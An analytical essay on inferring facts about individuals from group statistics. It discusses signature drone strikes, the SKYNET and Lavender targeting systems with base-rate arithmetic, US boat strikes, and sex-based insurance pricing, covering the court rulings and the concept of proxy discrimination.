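| Being in a known al-Qaeda compound | Lawful | A mainly civilian compound qualifies only during military use |
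| Being a man of military age in an area of known terrorist activity | Unlawful | Too little evidence |
| Consorting with known militants | Unlawful | Too little evidence |
| Travelling by truck in an armed group where al-Qaeda has control | Unlawful | Too little evidence |
| "Facilitating" terrorism | Depends on the act | Supplying ammunition during fighting counts; supplying food, lodging or money does not |

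The verdicts fit the arithmetic fairly well. In the invented district, a man who matched the signature of sex, age and place had a 2 per cent probability of being a fighter. Heller's warning about armed men also makes sense, since nearly all men in Yemen carry weapons. If every fighter and 95 per cent of other men have a gun, seeing a man with a gun raises the probability that he is a fighter from 2 per cent to 2.1 per cent.

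Heller points out that no international standard sets a figure for how sure an attacker must be. Article 50 of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions does, however, require an attacker who is in doubt about whether someone is a civilian to treat that person as one. The United States has not adopted the protocol. Talbert and Wolfendale, in *Drone Warfare, Civilian Deaths, and the Narrative of Honest Mistakes*, cite a commentator who says that the US military accepts only a duty to take feasible precautions in good faith. The reported counting rule resolved doubt in the opposite direction from Article 50, though it governed the record after a strike rather than the decision to attack. Lawyers could argue over whether a 95 per cent probability that the man is a combatant leaves doubt in the relevant sense, but at 29 per cent he is probably a civilian.

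Human rights law is stricter than humanitarian law because it forbids the arbitrary taking of life even outside war. Heller (2013), in *'One Hell of a Killing Machine'*, concludes that human rights law would rule out most of the signature strikes that humanitarian law permits.

### The case for striking unnamed people

Defenders of signature strikes compare them to conventional war, where soldiers do not know the names of the people they shoot at. The law doesn't require a name, and Heller accepts this by listing some signatures as lawful. But uniforms in a conventional war distinguish the enemy from civilians almost perfectly, while militants in Pakistan and Yemen often dressed and armed themselves like their neighbours. The comparison therefore supports killing people without knowing who they are, but not on weak evidence that they are militants.

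Defenders also appeal to military necessity, since an operator who waits for certainty may let dangerous people escape. *Two Problems with the "Near Certainty" Standard* (2013), another post on Opinio Juris, argues that a president must sometimes use force knowing that innocent people will die. It gives the example of a suicide bomber who approaches his victims using a small child as a shield. The law of war handles such cases through proportionality, which weighs the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage. The example is a good objection to an absolute ban on harming bystanders, but everyone in it knows who the bomber is, whereas in a signature strike the uncertainty is about the target. That uncertainty also reduces the expected military advantage, because a strike with a 29 per cent chance of killing a fighter will probably achieve nothing.

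Surveillance is the most direct answer to that arithmetic, because a drone crew may watch people for several days before anyone decides to fire, and can gather much more evidence than a single signature. Heller accepts that long tracking, together with intercepted calls and human informants, could show that somebody belongs to an armed group, but he doubts that this happened often. Signature strikes mostly hit low- and middle-ranking militants, who seldom justify an expensive investigation, and the most controversial strikes took place in parts of Pakistan and Yemen where the Americans were unlikely to have informants or intercepts.

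The last defense is that mistakes are unavoidable. In August 2021 a drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children, and the Pentagon called it an "honest mistake". Talbert and Wolfendale reply that people can be to blame for harm they did not foresee if they failed to foresee it because they cared too little about the victims. They cite Neta Crawford's finding that civilian deaths rose and fell as American rules of engagement changed. *Double Standards* (2021) offers similar evidence from Pakistan, where civilian deaths fell sharply after the administration began to apply the near-certainty standard, 18 to 30 months before Obama announced it. If a rule could prevent many of the deaths, they were not just an unavoidable result of using drones. The paper adds that such protection requires military trade-offs that officials may not want to make, so defenders can still object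 that protecting civilians has military drawbacks.

### A wedding convoy near Radda

On 12 December 2013 a convoy of 11 vehicles set out to take a bride from her family's home in central Yemen to the groom's village. It carried 50 to 60 people, most of them men, and several had brought assault rifles, as is customary at tribal weddings. They stopped on a remote mountain road near Radda to wait for a car with a flat tyre. At about half past four an American military drone fired four missiles, which killed 12 men and injured 15 other people. The dead were between 20 and 65 years old and included shepherds, farmers and migrant workers. None of them was on the Yemeni government's list of wanted militants.

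From the air, the party resembled one of Heller's unlawful signatures, a group of armed men travelling by truck where al-Qaeda is strong. An analyst would have been wrong to treat the rifles, the line of vehicles, the lonely road and the halt as independent reasons for suspicion, because a tribal wedding would explain the men, the rifles and the convoy together. A second sign that always comes with the first adds no information, so the 29 per cent figure from the invented district stays at 29 instead of rising to 89. Other evidence suggested that the men were not militants. The 11 vehicles were decorated with ribbons, and al-Qaeda's Yemeni branch usually used fewer vehicles when it wanted to move unnoticed.

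American officials said they were targeting a named man, Shawqi al-Badani, whom they held responsible for a plot against an American embassy. By that account, this was a personality strike that missed its target. Relatives and survivors denied that al-Badani was there. Baraa Shiban, a human rights worker who interviewed survivors two days later, suspected that the operators had seen men waiting in trucks and assumed they were militants. Some witnesses told a journalist that a different militant had been in the truck that the first missile hit and had jumped out in time, but even if that is true, it does not show whether the 12 men who died were militants.

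Two internal American investigations concluded that the strike had killed only militants. The investigators relied on drone footage and intelligence, and did not visit the site or speak to survivors. The CIA had told the military before the strike that it lacked confidence in the intelligence, and afterwards believed that some of the dead were probably civilians. Yemen's government first backed the American account, then apologised and arranged more than $1 million in compensation for the families. The investigations do not prove that anyone applied the military-age-male rule, but they had the same weakness, because nobody interviewed the men who might have cleared the dead.

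### The boat strikes

Since 2 September 2025 the United States has also been destroying boats in the Caribbean and the eastern Pacific that it accuses of smuggling drugs. President Trump says the country is in an armed conflict with drug cartels. A strike on 30 November 2026 killed six people. It was the 73rd that the military had disclosed, according to a count by the news agency UPI cited in Inquisitr's *US military kills 6 in Caribbean strike on alleged drug-trafficking boat* (2026). Another strike on 5 December killed two. The Drug War Chronicle's *US Kills Two More in Caribbean Boat Strike* (2026), published by a campaign group, reports that this brought the official death toll to 251, including 23 people who survived the explosions but whom rescuers never found.

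Officials have publicly claimed to know exactly whom they killed. Trump wrote after the first attack that the dead were "positively identified" members of the Venezuelan gang Tren de Aragua, according to a CNN report that KEYT carried. On 2 December 2025 the Pentagon's press secretary, Kingsley Wilson, said 21 strikes had killed 82 "narco-terrorists", as Olay (2025) reported in *Pentagon Provides Update on Operation Southern Spear*. She said the intelligence "absolutely confirms who these people are".

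But Sara Jacobs, a Democratic member of the House Armed Services Committee, said after a Pentagon briefing in October 2025 that officials had told her they did not need to identify the individuals on a boat, only to prove a connection to a designated group, even one "as much as three hops away", as The Week's *Pentagon unable to name boat strike casualties* reported. A hop is one step along a chain of contacts. If everyone dealt with 20 people and no two had a contact in common, more than 7,000 people would be three hops from any one gang member.

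Jacobs is a political opponent of the administration, but others have given similar accounts. The Intercept's *Pentagon Claims It "Absolutely" Knows Who It Killed in Boat Strikes* (2025) cites seven government officials who said the military had admitted in classified briefings that it did not know exactly whom it was killing. The Pentagon's language is also more cautious on paper. Its report to Congress for April to June 2026, summarised in Seapower's *Officials Provide Progress Update on Operation Southern Spear*, describes strikes on 19 vessels "suspected" of links to designated groups, with about 56 people dead or presumed dead. The statement on the November strike cited "confirmed intelligence" about the *vessel*. It called the six dead narco-terrorists but did not give their names or nationalities or say whether drugs were on board.

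The first boat attacked shows why identifying a vessel is not enough to identify its passengers. It carried 11 people, whereas almost every later strike killed between one and four. Smugglers have little reason to put 11 people on a drug run, and one official who attended a classified briefing said that the number had always stood out. Senior officers had watched the passengers on live video before the attack. Turse (2026), in *Top Pentagon Official Admits Boat Strike May Have Killed Victims*, reports that a high-ranking officer later told Congress behind closed doors that some of them may have been victims of human trafficking. Relatives of two Trinidadians killed in another strike have sued, saying that the men were returning home from farm work in Venezuela.

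These attacks resemble signature strikes in that officials infer what people are from a pattern, without establishing who they are. According to Deccan Chronicle's *US Military Kills 6 in Strike on Alleged Drug Boat* (2026), most of the military's statements mention known smuggling routes. Wilson said that every person the military had hit on a drug boat was a narco-terrorist. Being on the boat therefore determines how a person is labeled, as being a man in the strike zone did under the reported counting rule. The public cannot see the evidence in either case, and Task & Purpose reports that even the boat operation's mission statement is classified.

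The comparison fails on demography, because nothing that officials have disclosed suggests that they choose boats by the age or sex of the crew. They say that they have intelligence about each vessel. If so, it could be far stronger evidence than group membership, at least about the boat, but outsiders cannot judge how good it is. The DoW Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of U.S. Southern Command Joint Targeting Cycle* (2026) announces a review, begun in May 2026, of whether the military had followed its own targeting procedure. In late June the military paused the strikes, partly to evaluate its procedures, and it resumed them in August under revised guidance whose stated aim was to identify *vessels* linked to designated groups more reliably.

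Better identification would not answer the main legal objection to the boat strikes, either. The dispute over signature strikes is largely about whether the dead were fighting for al-Qaeda in an armed conflict, since the law allows an enemy to kill such men, but a smuggler is a criminal suspect. *The U.S. Has Killed 227 Civilians in Boat Strikes* (Turse, 2026) describes a secret Justice Department opinion that avoids this objection by treating the drugs as the military objective, arguing that they earn money for cartels at war with the United States. Heller had listed financing among the activities that do not make a person liable to attack. Ben Saul, the United Nations expert on counter-terrorism and human rights, reported in September 2026 that there were reasonable grounds to believe the strikes amounted to murder as a crime against humanity. The military says that every strike meets the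 legal criteria the Justice Department has set.

The defenders' argument from necessity is also weaker at sea. The Americans could seldom have arrested a suspect or searched his truck in the mountains of Pakistan. But American law enforcement agencies had long arrested people suspected of smuggling drugs, and a boat can be stopped to find out who is on it and what it is carrying.

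## Scoring a population for suspected militants

American officials chose the signatures for Pakistan and Yemen, and analysts applied them to people they were already watching. A machine-learning model can instead learn a pattern from the records of known militants and compare a whole population with it. Nobody has to decide in advance which behaviour is suspicious, and the model can score people no analyst has noticed. Because it scores so many people, even a very low error rate can produce many errors.

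### Looking for couriers in phone records

SKYNET was a US National Security Agency (NSA) programme that searched Pakistani phone records for people who might be carrying messages for al-Qaeda's leaders. The whistleblower Edward Snowden leaked slides about it. The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015) reproduces a June 2012 presentation in which analysts asked whether they could start from a handful of couriers' phones and find others that "behave similarly". They used metadata, which shows who called whom, when and from where, but not what anyone said.

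The analysts scored about 55 million phone identifiers using 80 features. Another set of slides published by The Intercept lists behaviour the programme looked for, such as trips between Peshawar and Lahore, overnight stays, frequent changes of SIM card or handset, and receiving calls without making any. These are not demographic traits, but travel and phone habits depend on where people live and the work they do, so the model could flag people because of their jobs as easily as for involvement in a conspiracy.

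The analysts had only seven known courier phones. They trained the model on six of them and on 100,000 random phones that they assumed belonged to ordinary people, then tested whether it could find the seventh. They repeated this for each courier phone. Comparing phones with the couriers' average profile gave a false positive rate of 20 per cent or more. A random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, lowered the rate to 0.18 per cent at a setting that missed half the couriers. The analysts then added phones from intelligence reports containing the word "courier", keeping those with "interesting" travel patterns, and the rate fell to 0.008 per cent. If they also used the added phones in the test, the improvement is partly circular, because they had picked those phones for the kind of behaviour the model detects.

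Suppose (the figure is invented) that 1,000 of the 55 million phones belonged to couriers.

| False positive rate | Couriers' phones flagged | Other phones flagged | False discovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.18% | 500 | 99,000 | 99.5% |
| 0.008% | 500 | 4,400 | 90% |

Popular Science's *Can The NSA’s Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* also gives a figure of 99,000. This is a count of phones, and the number of people may differ because some people have several phones and some families share one.

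The rates are uncertain. The miss rate is based on only seven courier phones, so each one accounts for about 14 percentage points, and 0.008 per cent of 100,000 test phones is only eight phones. Mic's *The NSA's Skynet Is Sounding More and More Like the Skynet* quotes the data scientist Patrick Ball, who warned that the results would be "ridiculously optimistic" if the agency had tested the model on the records used to train it. The analysts avoided this mistake with the couriers, but the slides do not make clear whether they also avoided it with the ordinary phones.

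They also did not need to pursue all 99,000 phones, because the model ranked them and an analyst could start at the top. Of the 500 highest scorers, 21 were already under surveillance, when fewer than one would be expected by chance. The analysts took this as a sign that they were "on the right track". It does suggest that the model had learned something, but a person under surveillance is not necessarily a courier, and there was no similar supporting evidence for the other 479 phones.

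The highest-scoring phone that had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore probably belonged to Ahmad Muaffaq Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. He had interviewed Osama bin Laden and other militant leaders, and a journalist who does that may travel and make calls much as a courier does. The slide labelled him a member of al-Qaeda, which he "absolutely" denied to The Intercept (2015). He was already on a terrorist watch list, so his high score seemed to show that the scoring worked. If he was telling the truth, the listing and the score were both mistaken, and their agreement was not evidence that the scoring worked.

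The public does not know whether a SKYNET score ever led to a drone strike. The NSA declined to explain how it used the results, and the slides provide for a "human in the loop" to assess them. Michael Hayden, a former head of the agency, said in 2014 that "we kill people based on metadata", but this does not show that SKYNET chose the targets. According to Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt*, such tools were more likely to be one of several sources for analysts and commanders. Zaidan sued in 2017, believing that his score had put him on an American kill list. In *Zaidan v. Trump*, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia dismissed his claim as speculative because he had not alleged that the United States had targeted even one person on the SKYNET list, without deciding whether that list and the kill list were connected.

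Just Security's commentary raises another difficulty, which applies even if the model is accurate. The law of war is meant partly to let civilians know what could put them in danger. A man can stay away from a militants' compound, but he would have little reason to think that changing his SIM card and staying overnight in Lahore could make him a suspect.

### A rating for almost everyone in Gaza

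In April 2024 the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Israel's army had used a similar method to decide whom to bomb. +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024) relies on six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who served in the war that followed Hamas's attack of 7 October 2023. They said that in earlier wars the army had approved attacks on the homes of a few dozen senior militants, after investigating each one. In this war, they said, the army wanted to target every member of Hamas's armed wing but did not know who the junior members were.

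The officers said the Lavender system used surveillance data to rate almost every one of Gaza's 2.3 million residents from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. At its peak it marked about 37,000 people as suspected militants. The magazine's examples of features come from a 2021 book in which the commander of Unit 8200, an elite intelligence unit, described a similar machine. They include being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house frequently. Changes of phone and address are poor clues during a war, when families flee and people lose their phones or give them away.

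The officers said that about two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had marked and judged the system 90 per cent accurate in identifying affiliation with Hamas. The army then approved sweeping use of its lists. Later writers have called this a 10 per cent error rate, which could mean two very different things. The table is based on the assumption that 40,000 of Gaza's residents were militants.

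| Meaning of "10 per cent error" | Share of whom | Civilians wrongly marked |
|---|---|---|
| False discovery rate | The 37,000 people marked | 3,700 |
| False positive rate | The 2.26 million civilians | 226,000 |

The figure must be a false discovery rate, because the staff checked only people whom Lavender had marked. A false positive rate of 10 per cent would be possible only if Lavender had scored fewer than 370,000 civilians, since with more it would have marked over 37,000 of them. If it marked 3,700 civilians, its false positive rate was about 0.16 per cent, close to SKYNET's 0.18 per cent. Yet nine in ten of Lavender's flags would be right, compared with one in 200 of SKYNET's in the example above, because militants were far more common in Gaza than couriers were in Pakistan.

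### Loose labels and a movable threshold

The figure of 3,700 may well be too low. With a sample of 300 people, the number could be from about 2,400 to 5,000, but the larger uncertainty is what the staff counted as a correct answer. Hamas also governed Gaza and employed police officers and other civil servants, so someone could be affiliated with it without belonging to its armed wing.

The same ambiguity affected the training data. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers among the examples. A model learns what distinguishes its positive examples from other people. Rescue workers might call one another at all hours and travel together towards bombed buildings, and a model that learned to treat this as a sign of militancy would give higher scores to ambulance crews who do the same.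 The civilians it misidentified would then mostly be people with particular jobs. If the staff who checked the sample used the same loose definition, they would have counted a civil defence worker as a correct result, much as the reported American rule counted dead men as combatants.

The army could also change the score at which a person became a target. A senior officer whom the magazine calls B. said that his superiors kept demanding more targets, and that on days without enough, "we attacked at a lower threshold". This added police officers and civil defence staff to the targets. A hypothetical example shows why the error rate does not stay at 10 per cent when the threshold changes.

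| Minimum score | Militants marked | Civilians marked | False discovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 18,000 | 2,000 | 10% |
| 80 | 24,000 | 13,000 | 35% |

Lowering the threshold adds 6,000 militants and 11,000 civilians, so about two-thirds of the new targets are civilians. The people with the highest scores are already on the list, and most people with middling scores are civilians because the civilian population is so large. An officer who still relied on the 10 per cent figure from the original sample would badly underestimate the risk. Patty and Penn's employer sets a cutoff according to the stakes, but B. says the army lowered its cutoff when it ran short of people to bomb.

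### Checking that the target was a man

The officers said the only identity check the army required before bombing a suspected junior militant's home was confirming that the target was male. The armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad have no women, so a female target meant that Lavender had probably made a mistake. One of them, B., spent about 20 seconds on each person, which was long enough to hear whether the voice was a man's. At that pace, one officer could get through 37,000 names in 26 eight-hour days, while a hundred analysts spending an hour on each name would need 46.

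The check is hard to fault as a use of group statistics. If the army is right that there are no female fighters, the check never releases a real fighter, and it saves any woman whom Lavender has marked in error. But it doesn't protect men who were wrongly marked. If 3,000 of 3,700 wrongly marked civilians were male, the check would remove the 700 women and reduce the false discovery rate from 10 per cent to 8.3 per cent. B. said that he had "zero added value as a human".

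The check also missed what B. described as the most common mistake, in which a militant had given his phone to a son, an older brother or another man. The person using the phone was male, so he passed it, and the army bombed him at home with his family. Two officers said the army had permitted the deaths of up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant, so a single mistake could kill a whole household for no military gain. One officer said Lavender had also marked some minors.

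Another officer defended the practice by saying that "in war, there is no time to incriminate every target" and that a junior militant did not justify the effort. Phelps's traveller reasons the same way, but only his own dinner is at stake. B. made a better argument when he said he trusted a statistical system more than "a soldier who lost a friend two days ago". He may have been right, but the army could have known that only by comparing Lavender's mistakes with those of human analysts under the same strain.

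### Israel's denial and what outsiders can verify

Israel's military rejected much of this account in a statement to the Guardian. It described Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence on militants, not a list of people eligible for attack. It denied using AI to predict whether someone is a terrorist and said its directives require analysts to examine every target independently.

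The military's denial of prediction is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University by the head of Unit 8200's AI centre. He described a system that found "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants, and said, "We rank the results and determine the threshold." He might have meant a system other than Lavender, and he too insisted that people make the final decision. The statement about independent examination is harder to test. Officers can ignore a directive, so the military could be describing its rules accurately even if the six officers' accounts of what happened are true.

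The Guardian's coverage does not independently confirm +972's accounts, because +972 had shared them with the newspaper (Fortune, 2024). The officers' stories also do not fully agree. One officer said that the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only for the first week or two of the war, but the army reportedly approved automatic use of the lists about two weeks in. It is therefore unclear how many of the 37,000 people the army attacked.

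According to RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a 2024 analysis from a British defence think tank, outsiders cannot fully verify +972's claims unless the military gives them access to its systems. The analyst nevertheless thought that the large number of targets made thorough human review less likely, and found no sign that the military was learning from its strikes. +972 claims that the military stopped assessing the results of attacks on junior militants, and without that feedback a model will repeat its mistakes.

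### What a human reviewer can add

Reviewers are most useful when they have evidence the model lacked. Suppose that 3,700 of 37,000 marked people are civilians, and that analysts with their own sources correctly clear four in five of them but also wrongly clear one militant in 20. The false discovery rate, the share of people still marked who are civilians, falls from 10 per cent to 2.3 per cent. If the analysts defer to the score and clear only one civilian in ten, the rate stays above 9 per cent.

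*Israel's Use of AI-DSS and Facial Recognition Technology*, a 2025 legal analysis from the Lieber Institute at the US Military Academy, gives reasons to expect people to defer to such systems. People tend to accept a computer's recommendation without checking it, and a high confidence score can influence how they interpret whatever they look at next. The analysis concludes that a 20-second check of someone's sex could never satisfy the legal duty to distinguish fighters from civilians. Its account of how Lavender worked comes largely from the +972 report, so it doesn't independently confirm the facts.

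People can also keep repeating a mistake without using a model. On 28 February 2026, American forces bombed a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, killing between 175 and 180 people, most of them girls aged 7 to 12. Much of the coverage focused on whether an AI chatbot was responsible. Baker (2026), in *AI got the blame for the Iran school bombing*, argued that chatbots had nothing to do with the targeting and blamed choices people had made over many years. According to the blog XUNICEF News and Views (2026), which discusses his article, failures of human judgement had kept the school on a target list for a decade. An officer who checked the target against that list would have found a match, so the check would not have revealed the mistake.

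## Insurance prices and the ban on using sex

Much of the dispute about targeting concerns facts that outsiders cannot check. Insurers have far better figures because they have counted deaths and car crashes for generations. Few people deny that women live longer than men on average, or that men cause more of the serious road accidents. Courts in the United States and Europe have accepted such statistics and still ruled against using them to charge men and women differently.

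### Longer lives and a pension fund

The Los Angeles Department of Water and Power paid retired men and women the same monthly pensions. Its female employees would on average live a few years longer and collect more payments, so the department made their pension contributions 14.84 per cent higher than men's. In *City of Los Angeles v. Manhart* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that this was illegal sex discrimination.

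Both sides accepted the statistics. The Court relied on the wording of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbids employers to discriminate against any *individual* because of that individual's sex. Many women die younger than the average man, and these women had taken home less pay because of their sex but would get no extra benefit in retirement to make up for it. The department replied that nobody can tell in advance which women these are, so men will subsidise women unless all women pay more. The Court answered that healthy workers already subsidise the medical care of less healthy ones, that unmarried workers subsidise the pensions of married ones, and that "nothing more than habit" made a subsidy between the sexes seem less fair.

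The subsidy would also have cost each man little, because there were five men to every woman. If men and women earned the same on average, a single rate that raised the same money would have cost men about 2.5 per cent more than before and women about 11 per cent less.

Chief Justice Burger, dissenting, thought it "only rational" to let employers rely on tables whose accuracy statisticians had repeatedly confirmed. He was right in the sense that using the tables raises expected accuracy. The majority did not deny this, but pointed out that actuaries could also find differences in life expectancy between races. Anyone who defends women's 14.84 per cent higher contributions on grounds of accuracy alone must therefore either accept higher pension charges for some races or explain why sex is different.

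The ruling was narrow enough that an employer could still set aside equal sums for everyone and let each retiree use the money to buy the largest pension available on the open market, where an insurer might offer a woman less per month than a man. The Court also refused to order refunds, because pension managers could reasonably have believed that the schemes it ruled against were legal.

### The European ban

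The European Union also applied the principle to private insurers. A 2004 directive required member states to stop insurers from charging individuals different premiums because of their sex. But it let member states opt out where accurate statistics showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk. Belgium opted out for life insurance. The consumer organisation Test-Achats and two men challenged the Belgian law. According to *Injustice by Generalization*, the men were paying more for life insurance than women of the same age.

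The European Court of Justice's *Association Belge des Consommateurs Test-Achats ASBL and Others v Conseil des ministres* (2011) abolished the opt-out from 21 December 2012. The judges reasoned that the directive aimed at equal premiums and treated men and women as being in comparable situations, so an exemption with no time limit worked against the directive's purpose. This argument about consistency does not establish that sex-based prices would be wrong if legislators had never promised to end them.

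Kokott (2010), in *Association Belge des Consommateurs Test-Achats ASBL and Others*, had given the judges a broader argument as advocate general, an official who advises the court before it rules. She called sex a "substitute criterion" for things that affect lifespan more directly, such as work, diet, drinking and exercise. (The American judges had similarly suggested that men die younger partly because they smoke more.) Insurers use sex because it is easy to record, but she did not think convenience could justify discrimination. She also argued that people have no more influence over their sex than over their race, and that nobody would let a health insurer use differences in skin cancer risk to set premiums by skin colour.

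The first argument depends on the facts. If insurers measured work, diet and everything else, and women still lived longer, sex would be more than a substitute for those factors. The comparison with race doesn't have this weakness, but it would also apply to inherited illnesses, which people can't influence either.

### Adverse selection and cross-subsidy

Insurers' main practical objection was adverse selection, in which a single price drives away low-risk customers and attracts high-risk ones. Suppose (the figures are invented) that a year's life cover costs an insurer £300 for the average man and £200 for the average woman, and equal numbers of each buy it. A price of £250 breaks even. But if half the women decide that £250 is too much, the average cost per remaining customer rises to £267. The insurer then has to raise its price, and more women may leave.

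Life Insurance International reports that the consultancy Oxera warned of this effect and forecast large changes in life insurance premiums. In Spain and Poland, women would pay about 40 per cent more and men 13 per cent less. In the Czech Republic, women would pay about 60 per cent more and men 17 per cent less. If men and women ended up paying the same price, the Spanish and Polish figures would mean men had been paying about 60 per cent more than women.

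Adverse selection happens only when customers can leave. Drivers must have third-party insurance by law, so a careful woman who dislikes the new price cannot go without it unless she stops driving. The Los Angeles scheme deducted contributions from its members' pay. The risk is greater for life insurance and private pensions, which people can choose not to buy. But Kokott noted that none of the governments or EU institutions in the case had argued that equal premiums would seriously endanger insurers' finances.

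Cross-subsidy is a separate objection, which applies even if no customers leave. A careful young woman who pays the same as a young man helps pay for young men's crashes. The American judges showed that subsidies between customers are normal in insurance, but this doesn't mean every subsidy is fair. Insurers often pool fit and unfit people because telling them apart would cost money, whereas finding out a customer's sex costs almost nothing.

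### Car insurance after the ban

A study for the German insurers' association had forecast that young women's car premiums would rise by 11 per cent, according to Insurance Post's *Young women could see 11% rise in car premiums*. In Britain, however, the comparison site GoCompare examined seven million quotes from November 2012 to November 2013 and found that premiums had fallen by £146 overall, as Newcastle University (2016) reports. Premiums rose only for women aged 17 to 20, by £9. But premiums may have been falling for other reasons, so these figures do not show what young women would have paid without the ban.

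The gap between men's and women's average premiums grew after the ban. Ledger Insights cites figures from another comparison site, Confused.com, showing a gap of £27 immediately after the ban, £51 two years later and £101 two years after that. The gap can grow without insurers breaking the law, because the ban requires the same price only for a man and a woman whose other details match, and men and women on average drive different cars, cover different distances and have different driving records. A general rise in premiums would also widen a gap measured in pounds.

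Insurers may have started to measure driving more directly. A new company, Drive Like a Girl, insured men and women who let it monitor their driving with a black box in the car. *Sheilas wheels within sheilas wheels*, a commentary, describes sex as a "cheap and cheerful" tool that insurers relied on until the ban. To the extent that black boxes explain the wider gap, insurers did what Kokott wanted and replaced the substitute with evidence of how each person drives, which would benefit careful men as well as careful women.

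Insurers may also have found stand-ins for sex, such as occupation. In *Indirect Gender Discrimination and the 'Test-Achats Ruling'* (2015), Stephen McDonald, an economist at Newcastle University, compared British car insurance quotes for different occupations before and after the ban. Among young drivers, whose risks differ most by sex, quotes for jobs held mostly by men rose relative to quotes for jobs held mostly by women. The timing makes this evidence persuasive. If plumbers crash more often because of the driving their work involves, insurers should already have been charging them for it, and the ban gave no reason to charge them more.

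Occupation is still a harder case than a feature such as shoe size, because someone's job can affect when, where and how far they drive. Shoe size has no plausible connection to driving except through sex.

### Why deleting sex changes the other prices

Occupation can start to stand in for sex without anyone at the insurer intending it. Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues (2024), in *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*, give the example of a car insurer whose model uses part-time work as a stand-in for being a woman. Suppose (the figures are invented) that a driver's monthly cost to the insurer, above some basic amount, is

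y = 2x + 10s

where x is 1 for someone who works full time and 0 for someone who works part time, and s is 1 for a man and 0 for a woman. Full-time work therefore adds £2 to the cost, perhaps because of commuting, and being a man adds £10. Suppose also that men make up 35 per cent of part-time workers and 65 per cent of full-time workers. The average value of s then rises by 0.3 when x goes from 0 to 1:

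average s = 0.35 + 0.3x

An insurer that deletes s from its data can only predict the average cost for each value of x. Substituting the second equation into the first gives

average y = 2x + 10(0.35 + 0.3x) = 3.5 + 5x

The charge for working full time has risen from £2 to £5. The extra £3 is the £10 effect of sex multiplied by the 0.3 difference in the share of men. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. A woman who works full time now pays £3 of her premium because so many other full-time workers are men.

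Any training method that rewards accuracy will produce 5 rather than 2, because 5 gives better predictions once sex is hidden. Deleting working hours as well would not solve the problem if other columns, such as occupation or annual mileage, also differ between men and women, because those columns would take over part of the effect in the same way. As this algebra predicts, McDonald found that the insurance price for a job changes when the insurer stops using sex, even though the job itself has not changed.

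### Rival definitions of a proxy

Scholars disagree about whether a feature like full-time work should count as a proxy for sex. The law professors Anya Prince and Daniel Schwarcz proposed in 2020 that a feature is a proxy if it predicts the outcome *only* because it correlates with the protected trait. Hellman (2025), in *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard*, illustrates this with a life insurer that cannot legally use genetic information. Its model instead uses membership of a Facebook support group for people with a particular genetic disease. Among people with the same genes, membership would not improve the insurer's predictions of their risk, so it is a proxy.

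Full-time work would not meet this definition, because it still adds £2 to a driver's cost when sex is held constant. Hellman thinks the definition also misses an important case. A lender's model may reject many Black applicants because of their postcodes, but postcodes are also related to wealth and income, which help predict repayment among people of the same race.

A second group of definitions is based on history. Hellman proposed, and then criticised, the idea that a feature is a proxy if past injustice explains its correlation with the trait. A similar view, held by the philosopher Gabrielle Johnson, requires a chain of causes going back to acts of discrimination against the group. Postcodes in segregated cities meet this definition. The Facebook group probably does not, since people with an inherited disease would seek each other out even in a society that had never mistreated them.

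American constitutional law defines discrimination by intent. In 1979 the Supreme Court considered a Massachusetts law that gave veterans a lifelong preference for state jobs, when about 98 per cent of veterans were men. The Court held that this was not sex discrimination unless legislators had adopted the preference *because* it would disadvantage women, and not merely knowing that it would. On this definition, a machine-learning model almost never uses a proxy unless somebody deliberately sets it up that way.

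Hellman argues that all three definitions reflect how people use the word "proxy", and that examples cannot establish which is correct. When people ask whether the Facebook group is a proxy for genes, she thinks they usually want to know whether the law should treat it *as if* it were genetic information. The answer depends on two further questions.

One question is what it means to treat someone worse "because of" a trait. If the phrase refers to the decision-maker's own reasons, only the intention test can be right, and software has no reasons of its own. If it refers to causes, all three definitions remain possible. The other question is why the law protects the trait. Hellman thinks it protects race and sex because treating people differently on those grounds is especially likely to demean them. On this view, a feature is legally a proxy if using it has a public meaning similar to that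 of using the trait itself.

On her view, a hiring model that marks down Wellesley graduates uses a proxy for sex because everyone knows that Wellesley is a women's college. Her view also implies, surprisingly, that a university does not use a proxy for race when it favours applicants whose parents have no degree, even if it chose that rule to admit more Black and Latino students. Postcodes in lending are a closer case. People associate them with race because of their notorious history. Her view depends on that association, while Johnson's depends on the history itself.

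Hellman's theory would probably permit higher car insurance prices for plumbers, since few people would see them as an insult to men. Kokott's reasons for protecting sex suggest that these prices are wrong. If it is wrong to make people pay for something they cannot influence, it is still wrong when £3 of the charge for their working hours reflects the sex of other people who work those hours. Hellman's theory also seems too lenient towards complex models, because forty details of someone's browsing might together reveal their sex almost perfectly yet have no public meaning.

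*The Algorithmic Racial Proxy* also concludes that choosing a definition is a political decision that no technical method can make. It objects that programmers now make this decision, often by intuition and with little legal guidance.

### Revealing a trait and using it

Whichever definition the law adopts, an auditor has to find the proxies. Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, distinguishes a feature's *capacity* (how accurately someone could work out the protected trait from it) from its *use* (whether it affects the model's predictions). A photograph of a face has a great capacity to reveal skin colour, as Weerts and colleagues observe, but a model that analyses the photograph doesn't necessarily use that information to anyone's disadvantage.

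*Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the difference with a bank that serves four postcodes, two mostly white and two mostly Black. If the bank lends only in the two white areas, it uses the racial information in the postcode, but if it lends in one white area and one Black area, it uses the postcode without that information, even though anyone could still infer race from the addresses. A bank could also conceal its use of race by offering loans to Black applicants who have shown little interest and will probably refuse. Its offers would then look balanced, and an auditor might have to examine the model's internal steps to discover this.

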